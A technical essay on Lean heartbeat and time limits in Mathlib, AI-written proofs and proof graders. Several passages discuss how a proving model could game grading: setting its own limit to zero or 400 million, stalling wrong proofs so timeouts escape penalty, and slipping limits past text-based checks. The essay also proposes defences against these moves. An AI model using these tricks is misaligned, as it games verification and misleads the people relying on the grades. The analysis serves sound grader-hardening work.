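Deliberate perturbation could still work with changes that affect Lean. Renaming a variable should make little difference, but changing the imports can, as it did for Nelson's instance search, because irrelevant facts divert that kind of search much as they divert Z3. A Lean counterpart to Mariposa could check each accepted proof with several sets of imports and several nearby versions of Mathlib, then compare the heartbeat counts. That would give some idea of whether a headroom of 1.2 is enough, which repeated runs of the same file cannot.

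Once Lean accepts a proof, the kernel can recheck the finished expression without rerunning the tactics, as long as the definitions and lemmas it refers to haven't changed. Dafny and F* mostly lack this fallback. Z3 can write out its proofs too, but Zhou and colleagues found that turning this feature on often made it fail on queries it could otherwise solve.

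## Heartbeat limits in human and machine-written Lean files

People were writing near-limit proofs before AI models were. In 2023, some Mathlib contributors dealt with a slow theorem by measuring how many heartbeats it needed and setting `maxHeartbeats` to that number. Morrison asked them to stop, and gave `set_option maxHeartbeats 1643256 in` as an example of a setting with "no useful content". A limit that tight fails as soon as a change earlier in the library makes the theorem slightly slower. Whoever made the change then gets the error, often in a file they have never opened.

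Jujian Zhang, whose code had prompted the complaint, apologised. Zhang had used Mathlib's `count_heartbeats` command to find the smallest limit that worked for the proof, rather than trimming the proof to fit a limit. Either practice leaves the count close to the limit, which is a problem for the histogram test described earlier, which plots each proof's count as a fraction of its own limit. A library full of limits like Zhang's would show a big pile just under 100% even if nobody had changed a proof, so the test is only safe where the author of the proof didn't choose the limit.

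### How much room to leave

Morrison's remedy was to set the limit to the smallest sufficient number of the form 200,000 × 2ᵏ. A theorem that needs 1,643,256 heartbeats, just over 1,600,000, therefore gets a limit of 3,200,000. Jireh Loreaux thought this was too loose, because a theorem could become almost twice as slow before anyone noticed, and suggested a limit 10–20% above what the theorem needs. Mario Carneiro suggested also rounding the result to two significant figures. With a 20% margin, the limit for the same theorem would be 1,971,907, which rounds to 2,000,000.

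The two rules give quite different headroom, depending on where the need happens to fall:

| Heartbeats needed | Doubling rule | Headroom | 1.2 rule | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210,000 | 400,000 | 1.90 | 250,000 | 1.19 |
| 331,174 (Tao's lemma) | 400,000 | 1.21 | 400,000 | 1.21 |
| 1,590,000 | 1,600,000 | 1.01 | 1,900,000 | 1.19 |
| 1,643,256 | 3,200,000 | 1.95 | 2,000,000 | 1.22 |

The third row shows a weakness of the doubling rule that nobody in the thread mentioned. The rule usually leaves plenty of room, but a theorem that needs just under one of the candidate numbers gets almost none. If needs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about one slow theorem in seven would have headroom below 1.1. The 1.2 rule never leaves less than about 1.14, even when rounding reduces the headroom.

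Morrison offered to change the command to use 1.2, but Mathlib's documentation still describes the doubling rule. It also includes advice to "resist the temptation to set the limit as low as possible", since unrelated changes will push the theorem over the limit. A variant of the command, `#count_heartbeats!`, runs the same code ten times and reports the range and standard deviation, so a contributor can check how much the count varies before choosing a limit.

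A heartbeat count can be too low even when it is steady. In Morrison's thread, Yury Kudryashov had a theorem that timed out even though the command reported a count below the limit. He suspected the `@[simps!]` attribute, which makes Lean generate extra lemmas after the main declaration. If the command didn't count that work, a limit based on its count would have been too low from the start.

### Why reviewers dislike a raised limit

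In the same thread, Marcus Rossel asked why one shouldn't just set the limit to 10,000,000,000 and forget about it. Carneiro replied that if the proof later became much slower, nobody would get a chance to review it. He called adding the option a "code smell", a programmers' term for something that may work but suggests a deeper problem. Here that problem is usually a proof that should be split into several lemmas, or a tactic searching in the wrong place.

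Other experienced contributors were blunter. When Li (2023) asked in *relate to (deterministic) timeout* how to raise the threshold for a very long proof, Morrison gave the command but added "But please please don't." Morrison advised keeping proofs to about ten lines. Li planned to raise the limit first and split up the proof afterwards, as most people probably do.

A raised heartbeat limit is sometimes a misleading sign of a badly written proof. In *maxHeartbeats*, a thread begun by Jeremy Tan (2023), Patrick Massot called raising the limit a last resort. Eric Wieser answered that Mathlib had sometimes raised a limit on purpose because the alternative was an ugly workaround. If a later version of Lean made the proof faster, there would be no workaround to remove. Morrison then tested this on an experimental branch where Lean ran considerably faster, and found that 29 of Mathlib's 31 raised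 limits were unnecessary there, so most of them had been needed because Lean was slow.

People also raise limits to save their own time. Kocsis was proving results by checking a large number of cases. In an earlier proof, adding a few lemmas had cut the work enough to avoid the heartbeat error, but the same approach failed on a harder one. Another contributor asked whether the proof was auto-generated, but it wasn't. Kocsis decided on "shorter proofs, more heartbeats" because the interesting part was finding the constructions, and speeding up the verification would have taken time away from finding more of them. An AI agent with thousands of theorems left to prove faces much the same tradeoff.

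Mathlib has since turned these opinions into automatic checks. According to Mathlib's *Style linters*, the warning about limits set without `in` is on by default in Mathlib and off elsewhere. The reason, Wieser explained in Nick_adfor's thread, is that a setting attached to one theorem makes it clear which parts of the code are slow. A second check, in Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax*, flags raised limits that have no comment explaining them, including the separate limit on instance search.

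At Morrison's request, the weekly table of known shortcuts that the github mathlib4 bot posts in *Technical Debt Counters* (2024) also counts raised limits. The count fell from 30 in June 2024, when it was first reported, to 2 by September 2025, and stayed between 1 and 3 for the rest of the year. In *Relative technical debt in PRs*, Testa (2024) announced that every proposed change to Mathlib would get an automatic summary of its effect on the same statistics, so a contributor who raises a limit can expect a reviewer to see it.

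### Who wrote the setting

In a machine-written file, a high limit can come from two places. The pipeline may put the same header at the top of every file, or the model may write the option itself. This made-up file has both:

```lean
import Mathlib
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000        -- pipeline's header

theorem a : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl           -- limit 400,000

set_option maxHeartbeats 4000000 in    -- written by the model
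theorem b : 2 + 3 = 5 := rfl           -- limit 4,000,000
```

The first setting is a decision by the developers and says nothing about what the model has learned. The second might be a response to a timeout, or just a habit picked up from the training data. Anyone counting raised limits in machine-written code should keep the two apart, and the simplest way is to look for variation. An identical line in every file probably comes from the pipeline, while values that differ from theorem to theorem probably come from the model. (This isn't foolproof, since a model that sees a header in every prompt may copy it into its answers.)

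The heartbeat limits set in file headers range from the 800,000 that Milikic and colleagues allow to 0, meaning unlimited, in Kim and Yun's sample prompt. Code not written by AI can also have a high limit. Robert reported a limit of one billion in the header of Lean code that a conventional program had generated from a description of the RISC-V processor design.

These choices are less careless than they would be in Mathlib. A person editing a library has to wait for Lean and benefits from an early warning that something has become slow. A pipeline that checks a proof once and moves on has little use for the warning, since its timer will stop anything that runs too long. The problem comes later, when someone trying to maintain the proof has no record of how much computation it should take. Unlike a limit of 0, a limit chosen by the doubling rule at least gives a rough idea, because 3,200,000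 implies that the theorem once needed between 1,600,000 and 3,200,000 heartbeats.

Some model-written proofs need more than Lean's default limit of 200,000 heartbeats. Gu and colleagues measured 75 proofs that the model Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote for problems from PutnamBench, which is based on a difficult university competition. The proofs used 221,000 heartbeats on average. Unless that figure adds together several lemmas per proof, at least one proof would have failed under the default. The average on the easier miniF2F problems was 36,300, so a typical proof there would have stayed within the limit.

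### Raised limits in the Fermat proof

The best published count is for the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and comes from an assessment by Claude that Anthropic quotes. About 11,700 of the project's files set their own heartbeat limits. The highest limit is 400 million, which is 2,000 times Lean's default, and some files have no limit. Files without their own setting use a package-wide default of 4 million, or 20 times Lean's.

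| Code | Date | Raised limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | May 2023 | 31 |
| Mathlib | June 2024 | 30 |
| Mathlib | September–December 2025 | 1 to 3 |
| Mathlib, the version under the Fermat proof | 2026 | 5 |
| Fermat proof | 2026 | about 11,700 files |

The Fermat proof is about six times as long as Mathlib, which explains part of the difference, but raised limits are still roughly 400 times as common in it per line of code. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because Mathlib has been cleaned up over years, and the proof was about two weeks old when Claude assessed it. Even so, Mathlib had only 31 raised limits when it was much younger, far fewer than the proof's 11,700.

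The package-wide default is a pipeline setting. The limits in individual files look more like the agents' own choices, since only some files have them and the values differ. But the assessment doesn't include the number of files that use each value, and some of the settings may have done nothing useful. For example, setting a file's limit to 400,000 heartbeats would lower it from the package's 4 million.

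Mathlib's rule about comments is meant to record why an author raised a limit, but the published proof has no comments to explain why each agent did so. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and the team removed them before release.

Probably very few of these proofs were close to their limits, judging roughly by the build time. The build took almost six hours on 96 cores, so it used at most 563 core-hours. That averages less than four seconds for each of the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. At the speed of Tao's lemma, four seconds is about 33,000 heartbeats, or less than 1% of the package default. The average could hide many slow theorems, but most of the lemmas must have finished far below their limits.

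At that speed, using up the highest limit, 400 million heartbeats, would take more than 13 hours, over twice as long as the entire build. The theorem with that limit can't have come near it unless it used heartbeats much faster than Tao's lemma did. An agent that sets such a high limit is doing what Rossel suggested, choosing a number so large that it never has to revisit the limit.

This also makes it unlikely that heartbeats caused most of the 5,672 repairs the project needed after upgrading to a newer version of Lean. A proof that uses 1% of its budget can become 50 times slower and still pass. Lemmas that changed name or form are a more likely cause. Individual instance searches could also have hit their own limit.

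There seem to be no comparable published counts for Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle or ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Both have produced public Lean files, so anyone could count the heartbeat limits with a text search. It would be harder to separate the limits set in headers from those the models set themselves, and to measure how many heartbeats each theorem needs.

### Complaints from users, and the replies

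Users of machine-written proofs complain about length and style much more than about heartbeats. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, Sharpe (2026) posted a small example in which Aristotle proved that a function is continuous. Its proof showed that each term is continuous, then that the sum is, and then converted the result into the required form. Sharpe's own proof unfolded the definition and called one tactic, `fun_prop`. Sharpe reported that Aristotle's proofs typically triggered linter warnings.

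Tudor Achim of Harmonic agreed that the shorter proof looked much better and told users to "stay tuned" about the warnings. Another user, Nick Adfor, reported spending a lot of time removing `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic, from Aristotle's output. Nobody in the thread mentioned heartbeats or proofs that stopped working on a second machine. The problem may be rare, or most of these users may have checked a proof only once, soon after receiving it, with the Lean version it was written for.

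Sharpe suggested that once Aristotle has a proof, it should try removing and varying parts to find a simpler one, but said a longer proof might sometimes be worth having, for instance if it checks faster or survives changes better.

Claude's assessment of the Fermat proof is harsher than anything users wrote about Aristotle. It lists the heartbeat settings under "Fragile and expensive" and predicts that the files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, including the one on heartbeats. According to the project's README, the proof isn't meant for Mathlib in its current form. Fixing the settings wouldn't be enough, since Mathlib also expects contributors to disclose their use of AI and understand everything it wrote. More than 2,600 proposed changes are already waiting, so reviewers are unlikely to work out for themselves why a theorem needs 400 million heartbeats.

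### Shorter proofs that take longer to check

Simplifying a proof usually makes it faster, but sometimes slows it enough that a proof safely within the limit could time out. Gu and colleagues timed each proof before and after ProofOptimizer shortened it, excluding the time Lean spends loading its libraries. 114 of 194 proofs on miniF2F and 50 of 75 on PutnamBench became more than 10% faster. Two of Seed-Prover's very long proofs of 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems also sped up, by 25% and 81%.

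A 10% change is not far above the 8% timing noise assumed earlier, so some of the smaller speedups may not be real. The four examples that Gu and colleagues describe in detail are far too large to be noise:

| Problem | What the shorter proof changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad inequality | Dropped most of the hints given to a search tactic | 5.57 s | 1.20 s |
| Remainder problem | Replaced a check of 448 numbers with one call to `omega` | 2.50 s | 0.50 s |
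| Sum of a sequence | Replaced a general formula with term-by-term expansion | 0.91 s | 10.84 s |
| Greatest common divisor problem | Dropped a step that eliminated most cases early | 4.87 s | 74.63 s |

In the last example, the problem has two unknown whole numbers, m and n, and the proof rules out every pair in which both are at most 71. The original proof tries `omega`, an arithmetic tactic, on each value of m. This eliminates 69 of the 71 values, so Lean only has to check every n for the other two, about 140 pairs. ProofOptimizer deleted the `omega` step because the proof is still valid without it, so Lean then has to check all 5,041 pairs.

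Under a 60-second limit, the original has a headroom of about 12 and the shortened version has 0.8. The shortened version of the sequence problem would pass a 13-second limit with a headroom of 1.2, down from 14. The program was minimising length, and the proof ended up near 13 seconds by chance. But a researcher who found it in a collection checked with a 13-second limit might think the model had tuned it to the cutoff.

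When Gu and colleagues had the same program minimise heartbeats instead of length, the average fell from 36,300 to 10,400 on miniF2F and from 221,000 to 111,000 on PutnamBench, which is well below Lean's default limit. The proofs were still much shorter than the originals. On miniF2F they averaged 96 tokens, down from 334, compared with 75 when the program minimised length.

Most of the reduction in heartbeats must have come from finding different arguments, because deleting useless steps barely helped. Before using the model, Gu and colleagues ran an automatic cleanup that removes tactics with no effect. It shortened the miniF2F proofs by 9.2% on average but reduced their heartbeats by only 0.2%. An agent that needs to get a proof under a heartbeat limit will therefore gain little from this kind of cleanup.

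### Has anyone caught a model trimming a proof to fit?

No published file or agent log seems to show a model reducing a proof's heartbeats or running time until it just fit within the limit. The clearest examples of tuning come from people. Kocsis, for example, described adding lemmas until the heartbeat error went away, though nobody measured how close the finished proof came to the limit.

ProofOptimizer's heartbeat run is deliberate tuning by a machine, but it had no cutoff. The program kept searching for proofs that used fewer heartbeats even after its proofs were well inside any reasonable limit, so it increased headroom. Cheng's competition entry did the same because the scoring rewarded every reduction.

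Anthropic's excerpts from the Fermat run are the closest thing to a suitable log. In one, an agent reads a Lean error, works out that two different things in Mathlib share the name Gamma, and decides how to fix the file. An agent that hit a heartbeat limit and trimmed its proof would presumably leave a similar record. None of the published excerpts contains one, but this is weak evidence that it didn't happen. The excerpts are a tiny part of eleven days of work by many agents, and Claude mostly picked them for important moments in the mathematics, which are unlikely to include trimming a lemma by 5% to avoid a timeout.

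The agents in that project also probably did little trimming, because they could raise the limit with one line, whereas making a proof use fewer heartbeats might take several attempts and could break it. They seem to have raised the limit often, since 11,700 files set their own. A better place to look for trimming would be the logs of an agent that gets Lean's timeout errors but can't change the limit.

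## How graders set budgets and hold submissions to them

Whether a model can raise its own limit depends on the grader. Some graders run a file with whatever `set_option` lines it contains, while others replace the file's header with their own. Graders also differ in how long they let Lean run and how they treat a proof that runs out of time, so the same proof can earn a reward in one pipeline but not another.

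### Published budgets

Services with many users let each caller choose a budget, whereas a research group usually picks one for a whole experiment. Axiom Math's AXLE stops a request after 120 seconds unless the caller asks for more, up to 900, according to its *Tool Troubleshooting* page. AXLE also limits each request to 16 GB of memory. Callers can set Lean's options too, and the example in Axiom Math's *verify_proof* sets the heartbeat limit to 400,000. Lean Runner's *lean_server.proof package* documents another such server, with defaults of 300 seconds and 8,192 MB of memory.

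The table compares these services with graders from earlier sections. A dash means that the developers give no figure.

| Grader | Heartbeat limit | Time limit | Machine or memory | What happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milikic and colleagues, training | 800,000 | 60 s (13 s in one run) | 64 Lean processes | No reward, and a penalty of 0.02 |
| Milikic and colleagues, benchmark collection | 800,000 | 180 s | Two AMD EPYC 7543 processors, 1,008 GiB | No label |
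| Milikic and colleagues, final evaluation | 800,000 | 180 s | – | No credit for the attempt |
| Kim and Yun | None (set to 0) | 15 s in the main runs | – | Every tactic scores 0 |
| Li and Li | 400,000 | 120 s | – | No success, though infrastructure failures get a retry |
| Ma and colleagues | Not applicable | 30 s for Dafny, 90 s for Nagini | – | Failure to verify |
| *Kimina Lean Server* | Whatever the file sets | 120 s in the examples | 72 processors, 540 GB in the benchmark | The caller decides |
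| Axiom Math's AXLE | The caller's choice | 120 s, up to 900 s | 16 GB per request | A separate error, with no verdict |
| Lean Runner | – | 300 s | 8,192 MB | – |
| Harmonic | – | – | Nearly 500,000 rented processors at peak | – |

Lean also hosts lean-eval, a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems. Its page gives no time or heartbeat limit. A solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator.

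*Kimina Lean Server* describes no heartbeat limit. The server separates a file's imports from everything after them, keeps the imports loaded and runs the rest unchanged, so any `set_option` line takes effect. Li and Li built their grader on this server and added the 400,000-heartbeat limit themselves.

Where a grader has two limits, one usually stops a long proof well before the other would. In Milikic and colleagues' training runs, a single theorem that uses heartbeats as fast as Tao's lemma would reach the 60-second time limit first. In their final evaluation, which allows 180 seconds, it would reach the heartbeat limit first, after 97 seconds, so tripling the time limit gives it only about 60% more time. A file with several lemmas gains more because the heartbeat count restarts with each one. In Li and Li's grader, the heartbeat limit would stop such a theorem after 48 seconds, so the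 120-second timer mostly matters for files with several heavy parts or for work that heartbeats don't measure.

It is safer to set a longer limit for evaluation than for training. A proof that finishes within 60 seconds uses at most a third of a 180-second limit on the same machine. With a shorter limit for evaluation, the model could lose credit for proofs that training had rewarded, which may have happened to Kim and Yun's 30-second model. At the longer limit, 418 of the 81,660 candidates in the benchmark collection (0.5%) timed out, compared with 3.5% of the training rollouts, although the candidates came from different provers and partly from different problems.

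A time limit in seconds means little unless the machine is specified too. *Kimina Lean Server* turned off simultaneous multithreading (which lets two programs share one processor core) for its benchmark because it can make run times less predictable. This is a simple way to reduce timing noise, but the machine then runs fewer programs at once.

A service's budget can also change over time. Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine* lists changes made to AXLE in 2026. In March the maximum time limit rose from 5 minutes to 15, but a bug cut some requests off early until 8 April. On 1 July the service began replacing a file's imports by default, which can change the file's heartbeat count. Timeouts got their own error type two weeks later. A timeout from March might therefore not recur today, even with the same file and the same requested limit.

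### What a timeout should count as

Counting a timeout as a failed proof is simple, but it is wrong whenever the proof is valid. An alternative is to treat the timeout as missing data, as Milikic and colleagues did for their benchmark. In reinforcement learning, that would mean excluding the rollout from its group.

In the earlier group of eight, three proofs pass, four are wrong and one valid proof times out. If the grader counts the timeout as a failure, the timed-out proof gets an advantage of −0.77. If the grader leaves that proof out, it gets 0, so the model no longer learns to avoid it. The other seven then get +1.15 for passing and −0.87 for failing.

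But a wrong proof that stalls until the timeout would then also get 0 instead of −0.87. A model could learn to stall whenever it couldn't find a proof, and each stalled proof would occupy a processor for the full minute. A timeout penalty would remove this incentive only if it were close to the penalty for a wrong proof, which would bring back most of the original problem.

The Kernel Arena compares programs that check finished Lean proofs. A test that exceeds the time limit counts as "declined" and doesn't affect a checker's correctness score. But among checkers with the same number of errors, those that can't get through Mathlib rank below those that can, so declining every difficult test is a poor strategy. Developers could use a similar rule for provers, ranking them by theorems proved and reporting timeouts separately.

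Retrying makes sense when the machine caused the failure. AXLE retries after a crash, but it reports a timeout to the caller, who can decide whether to spend more time on the proof. In Harmonic's system, a program called the router assigns work to machines, and if one disconnects, the router can send its unfinished requests to another. But a proof that exhausts the memory could also take a machine down, and the router might then send that proof to another machine and crash it too. A cap on retries limits these repeated crashes. In their multi-attempt experiments, Li and Li retried up to three times after a crash before recording the attempt as unsuccessful.

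Retrying after a timeout is riskier. Milikic and colleagues allowed a second attempt when they compared their pipeline with the *Kimina Lean Server*. With the 8% timing noise assumed earlier, one retry raises the chance that a 66-second proof passes a 60-second limit from 12% to 22%.

### Keeping a submission within its limit

A grader can stop a submission from choosing its own budget by rebuilding the file. Suppose a model submits this:

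```lean
import Mathlib
set_option maxHeartbeats 0

theorem t (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := by
  simp
```

The grader keeps only the proof, here the single word `simp`, and puts it in a new file:

```lean
import Mathlib                         -- fixed header
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000        -- grader's limit

theorem t (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := by    -- official statement
  simp                                 -- from the submission
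```

Li and Li's grader removes the model's own header, along with any limit in it, and prevents the model from swapping the theorem for an easier one.

Rebuilding can cause failures when the official statement is out of date. Thirty of Li and Li's problems used a notation for sums and products that the grader's version of Mathlib no longer accepted. All 6,360 attempts on those problems failed with the same error, whatever the model wrote.

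The next step is to look for options set inside the proof, since Lean accepts `set_option … in` partway through one. If the grader allows separate lemmas, a model can also put the option before each lemma. Milikic and colleagues search each submission for forbidden words such as `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`, after masking comments and quoted text so that harmless mentions don't count. `set_option` isn't on their list, so a proof could apparently raise its own heartbeat limit, though the 60-second timer would still apply.

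Graders can look only for `maxHeartbeats` and `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`, and lower any value above the official limit. A proof that still passes didn't need the higher limit. This rule is better than rejecting every proof that contains `set_option`, which would be too strict because many options have nothing to do with resources, and a model may add a heartbeat line to every file, even when the proof doesn't need one.

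A similar check by Ma and colleagues for Dafny and Nagini rejects programs that assume what they were meant to prove, but allows such assumptions if the benchmark's author wrote them. A Lean grader should likewise leave a raised limit alone if it came with the official statement.

Ma and colleagues also score a program that cheats in this way below an honest partial proof. That would be excessive for a submission that raises the limit, because running its proof under the official limit is penalty enough.

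Searching the text can fail because a Lean file can define new notation that expands into other commands. Milikic and colleagues note that their search doesn't block this. A grader could also measure how many heartbeats each declaration used and compare that with the official limit, regardless of any limit set in the file.

Submitted code can affect even that measurement, by accident or on purpose. A Lean file can contain programs, such as new tactics, as well as proofs, and Lean runs those programs in the same process that counts heartbeats. The operating system therefore has to enforce the final limit by stopping Lean when it uses too much time or memory. AXLE runs each request in a separate process that has no network access and can't write files. The timer should also cover any programs that Lean starts, such as the external solver behind `bv_decide`.

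The memory limit helps determine how many proofs a machine can check at once. The machine Milikic and colleagues used for collection had 1,008 GiB for 64 Lean processes, or almost 16 GiB each. The machine in the *Kimina Lean Server* benchmark had 7.5 GB per processor, so it couldn't run a Lean process on every processor if each used the full 16 GB that AXLE allows. If a grader stops a process that has Mathlib in memory, it has to load the library again, which took about four seconds in the comparison described earlier.

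### What Comparator and SafeVerify check

Comparator and SafeVerify guard against false claims of proof, but neither sets a resource limit. According to the *Comparator* entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the tool guarantees that a passing solution proves the same statement as the official file, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by Lean's kernel. Comparator first builds both files in a sandbox that restricts where they can write, then compares the statements and runs the solution through the kernel again.

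Comparator has no setting that limits time, memory or heartbeats. The organiser controls the project's configuration and can set a default heartbeat limit there, but a `set_option` in the solution would override it. Comparator's own rules therefore let lean-eval entrants choose their heartbeat limits.

According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled Lean files, rechecks both in the kernel, and compares their names and statements. It allows only the three standard axioms and rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. Because the tactics have already finished running by then, SafeVerify can't detect whether they used 2,000 heartbeats or 400 million. A grader has to enforce any limit during compilation.

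The axiom check also lets graders rely more on heartbeats, because it catches proofs that use `native_decide`. This tactic proves a statement by compiling and running a program, the kind of work heartbeats measure worst. It adds axioms beyond the standard three, so all the strict checkers reject it by default.

Xin and colleagues had to add their own 600-second limit when they compared AXLE with Comparator. They also ran SafeVerify on the same 1,000 requests, with a 16-processor machine checking four at a time.

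| Checker | Median time | Total time | No verdict within 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's strict check | 0.97 s | 2.6 hours | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 10.3 hours | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 42.0 hours | 62 |

AXLE has no second kernel check, which a file written to deceive it could exploit. Xin and colleagues found no such case among the 1,000 requests, but Axiom Math recommends the slower tools for untrusted code.

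They did find that SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that both AXLE and Comparator accepted. Each proof had private helper lemmas. Lean stores private lemmas under names that include the file name, so SafeVerify reported the lemmas as missing. The seven proofs were about 12% of the valid proofs in the sample, far more than the estimated share of accepted proofs in Milikic and colleagues' sample that would fail a rerun.

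The choice of kernel also matters for a time limit on the kernel check, since a proof that finishes well within the limit on one kernel could time out on another. Comparator can run a second kernel, nanoda, alongside the official one. In the Kernel Arena, nanoda checks all of Mathlib in 16.0 minutes, about half the official kernel's 33.7. But on a small test called let-fold, nanoda takes about 2 seconds, 31 times as long as the official kernel's 0.06.

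### Remedies and their costs

A grader can keep near-limit proofs out of a collection by accepting only those with some headroom. If every later check allows 400,000 heartbeats and the required headroom is a factor of 1.2, the grader would divide the limit by 1.2 and accept proofs that need up to 333,333. This takes no extra computation, but it rejects some valid proofs.

Under the assumptions used earlier for Milikic and colleagues' 60-second limit, an estimated 140 to 540 of the roughly 15,000 accepted proofs in their training sample took more than 50 seconds. A headroom rule of 1.2 would have rejected these proofs, but only 20 to 70 of the accepted proofs would have failed a rerun. The rule would therefore reject about seven proofs for each failure it prevented. That is too many to lose during training, but the rule could be worthwhile for a library that people will maintain for years.

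The grader could instead send such proofs back to the agent and ask for a faster version. An agent that trims its proof until it just passes would then stop slightly below 333,333, which still leaves enough margin below 400,000.

Graders could instead rerun only the proofs that used more than 90% of the time limit. In the same sample, that would be 80 to 270 proofs, and checking them again would add about 1–2% to the processor time. A rerun proof has to pass both times, since accepting it after either pass would let in more fragile proofs. Even then, a proof with a median time of 57 seconds would be accepted 55% of the time. Rerunning doesn't help with a proof close to its heartbeat limit unless the grader also changes the imports or the Lean version.

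With a larger budget for the final verdict, graders accept valid proofs they would otherwise discard, and fewer proofs finish near the cutoff. If run times in the sample are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, about 120 accepted proofs fall within 10% of the 60-second limit, compared with only about nine for a 180-second limit. The real drop would probably be smaller, because some proofs take far longer than this model predicts. Graders would also have to raise the heartbeat limit, or it would stop many of the same proofs.

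Rechecking timeouts with a longer limit can take a lot of processor time. Rechecking the 870 timed-out rollouts with a 600-second limit must have taken between 25 and 145 processor-hours, compared with at most 180 for checking the whole sample the first time. A training pipeline could avoid most of that by rechecking timeouts only when no other proof of the theorem passed. A rescued proof helps training most in those cases, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

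Counting processor instructions would make time limits more consistent across machines. The Kernel Arena converts instruction counts into time at a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, so a 60-second limit would be 360 billion instructions on any machine. Unlike heartbeats, instruction counts cover work that allocates little memory. But the same program can need a different number of instructions on another type of processor, and some rented machines don't let users read the instruction counter. A grader would still need an ordinary timer, because a program that is waiting executes almost no instructions.

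The easiest remedy is to record the heartbeat count with every verdict. This would show which proofs are close to their limits before an update breaks them, though it wouldn't make any proof less fragile. AXLE already returns the milliseconds spent on each stage, but its documentation lists no heartbeat count. It has served more than 500 million requests, and storing an eight-byte count for each would take about 4 GB. A useful record also includes the limit, the imports, and the Lean and Mathlib versions. The grader has to turn off threaded elaboration, which could slow some checks, because otherwise the count may miss much of the work.

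A grader could also keep the compiled proof, so that later checks run only the kernel, not the tactics. This works with SafeVerify, and Comparator can use a complete set of compiled files in the same way. But the compiled proof is no longer useful after an upgrade, which is when a near-limit proof is most likely to fail.

### Valid proofs that need a high limit

There is a good argument against strict heartbeat limits, since a proof that needs 4 million heartbeats is just as valid as one that needs 4,000. Nelson found that a change in imports alone can multiply the count, so it isn't a good measure of mathematical difficulty either. A low limit could penalise whole areas of mathematics because Lean's search is slow there. By this argument, lean-eval is right to accept any correct solution.

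The argument shows that a grader shouldn't call a slow proof wrong, but each check still uses computing time. Lean can run for hours on a leaderboard that receives a few solutions to hard problems, but not in a training pipeline that checks 1,024 proofs per step. Generous limits for final verdicts and strict ones for training would suit both, as long as the grader reports which limit it used.

Splitting a long proof into lemmas often makes a raised limit unnecessary, but only if the grader accepts separate lemmas. AXLE, SafeVerify and Comparator do, since they look for the official theorem by name and allow other declarations around it. If a grader extracts only the proof of the main theorem, intermediate steps have to go inside that proof, where they all share one budget. Such a grader should set a higher heartbeat limit to be equally fair to long proofs.
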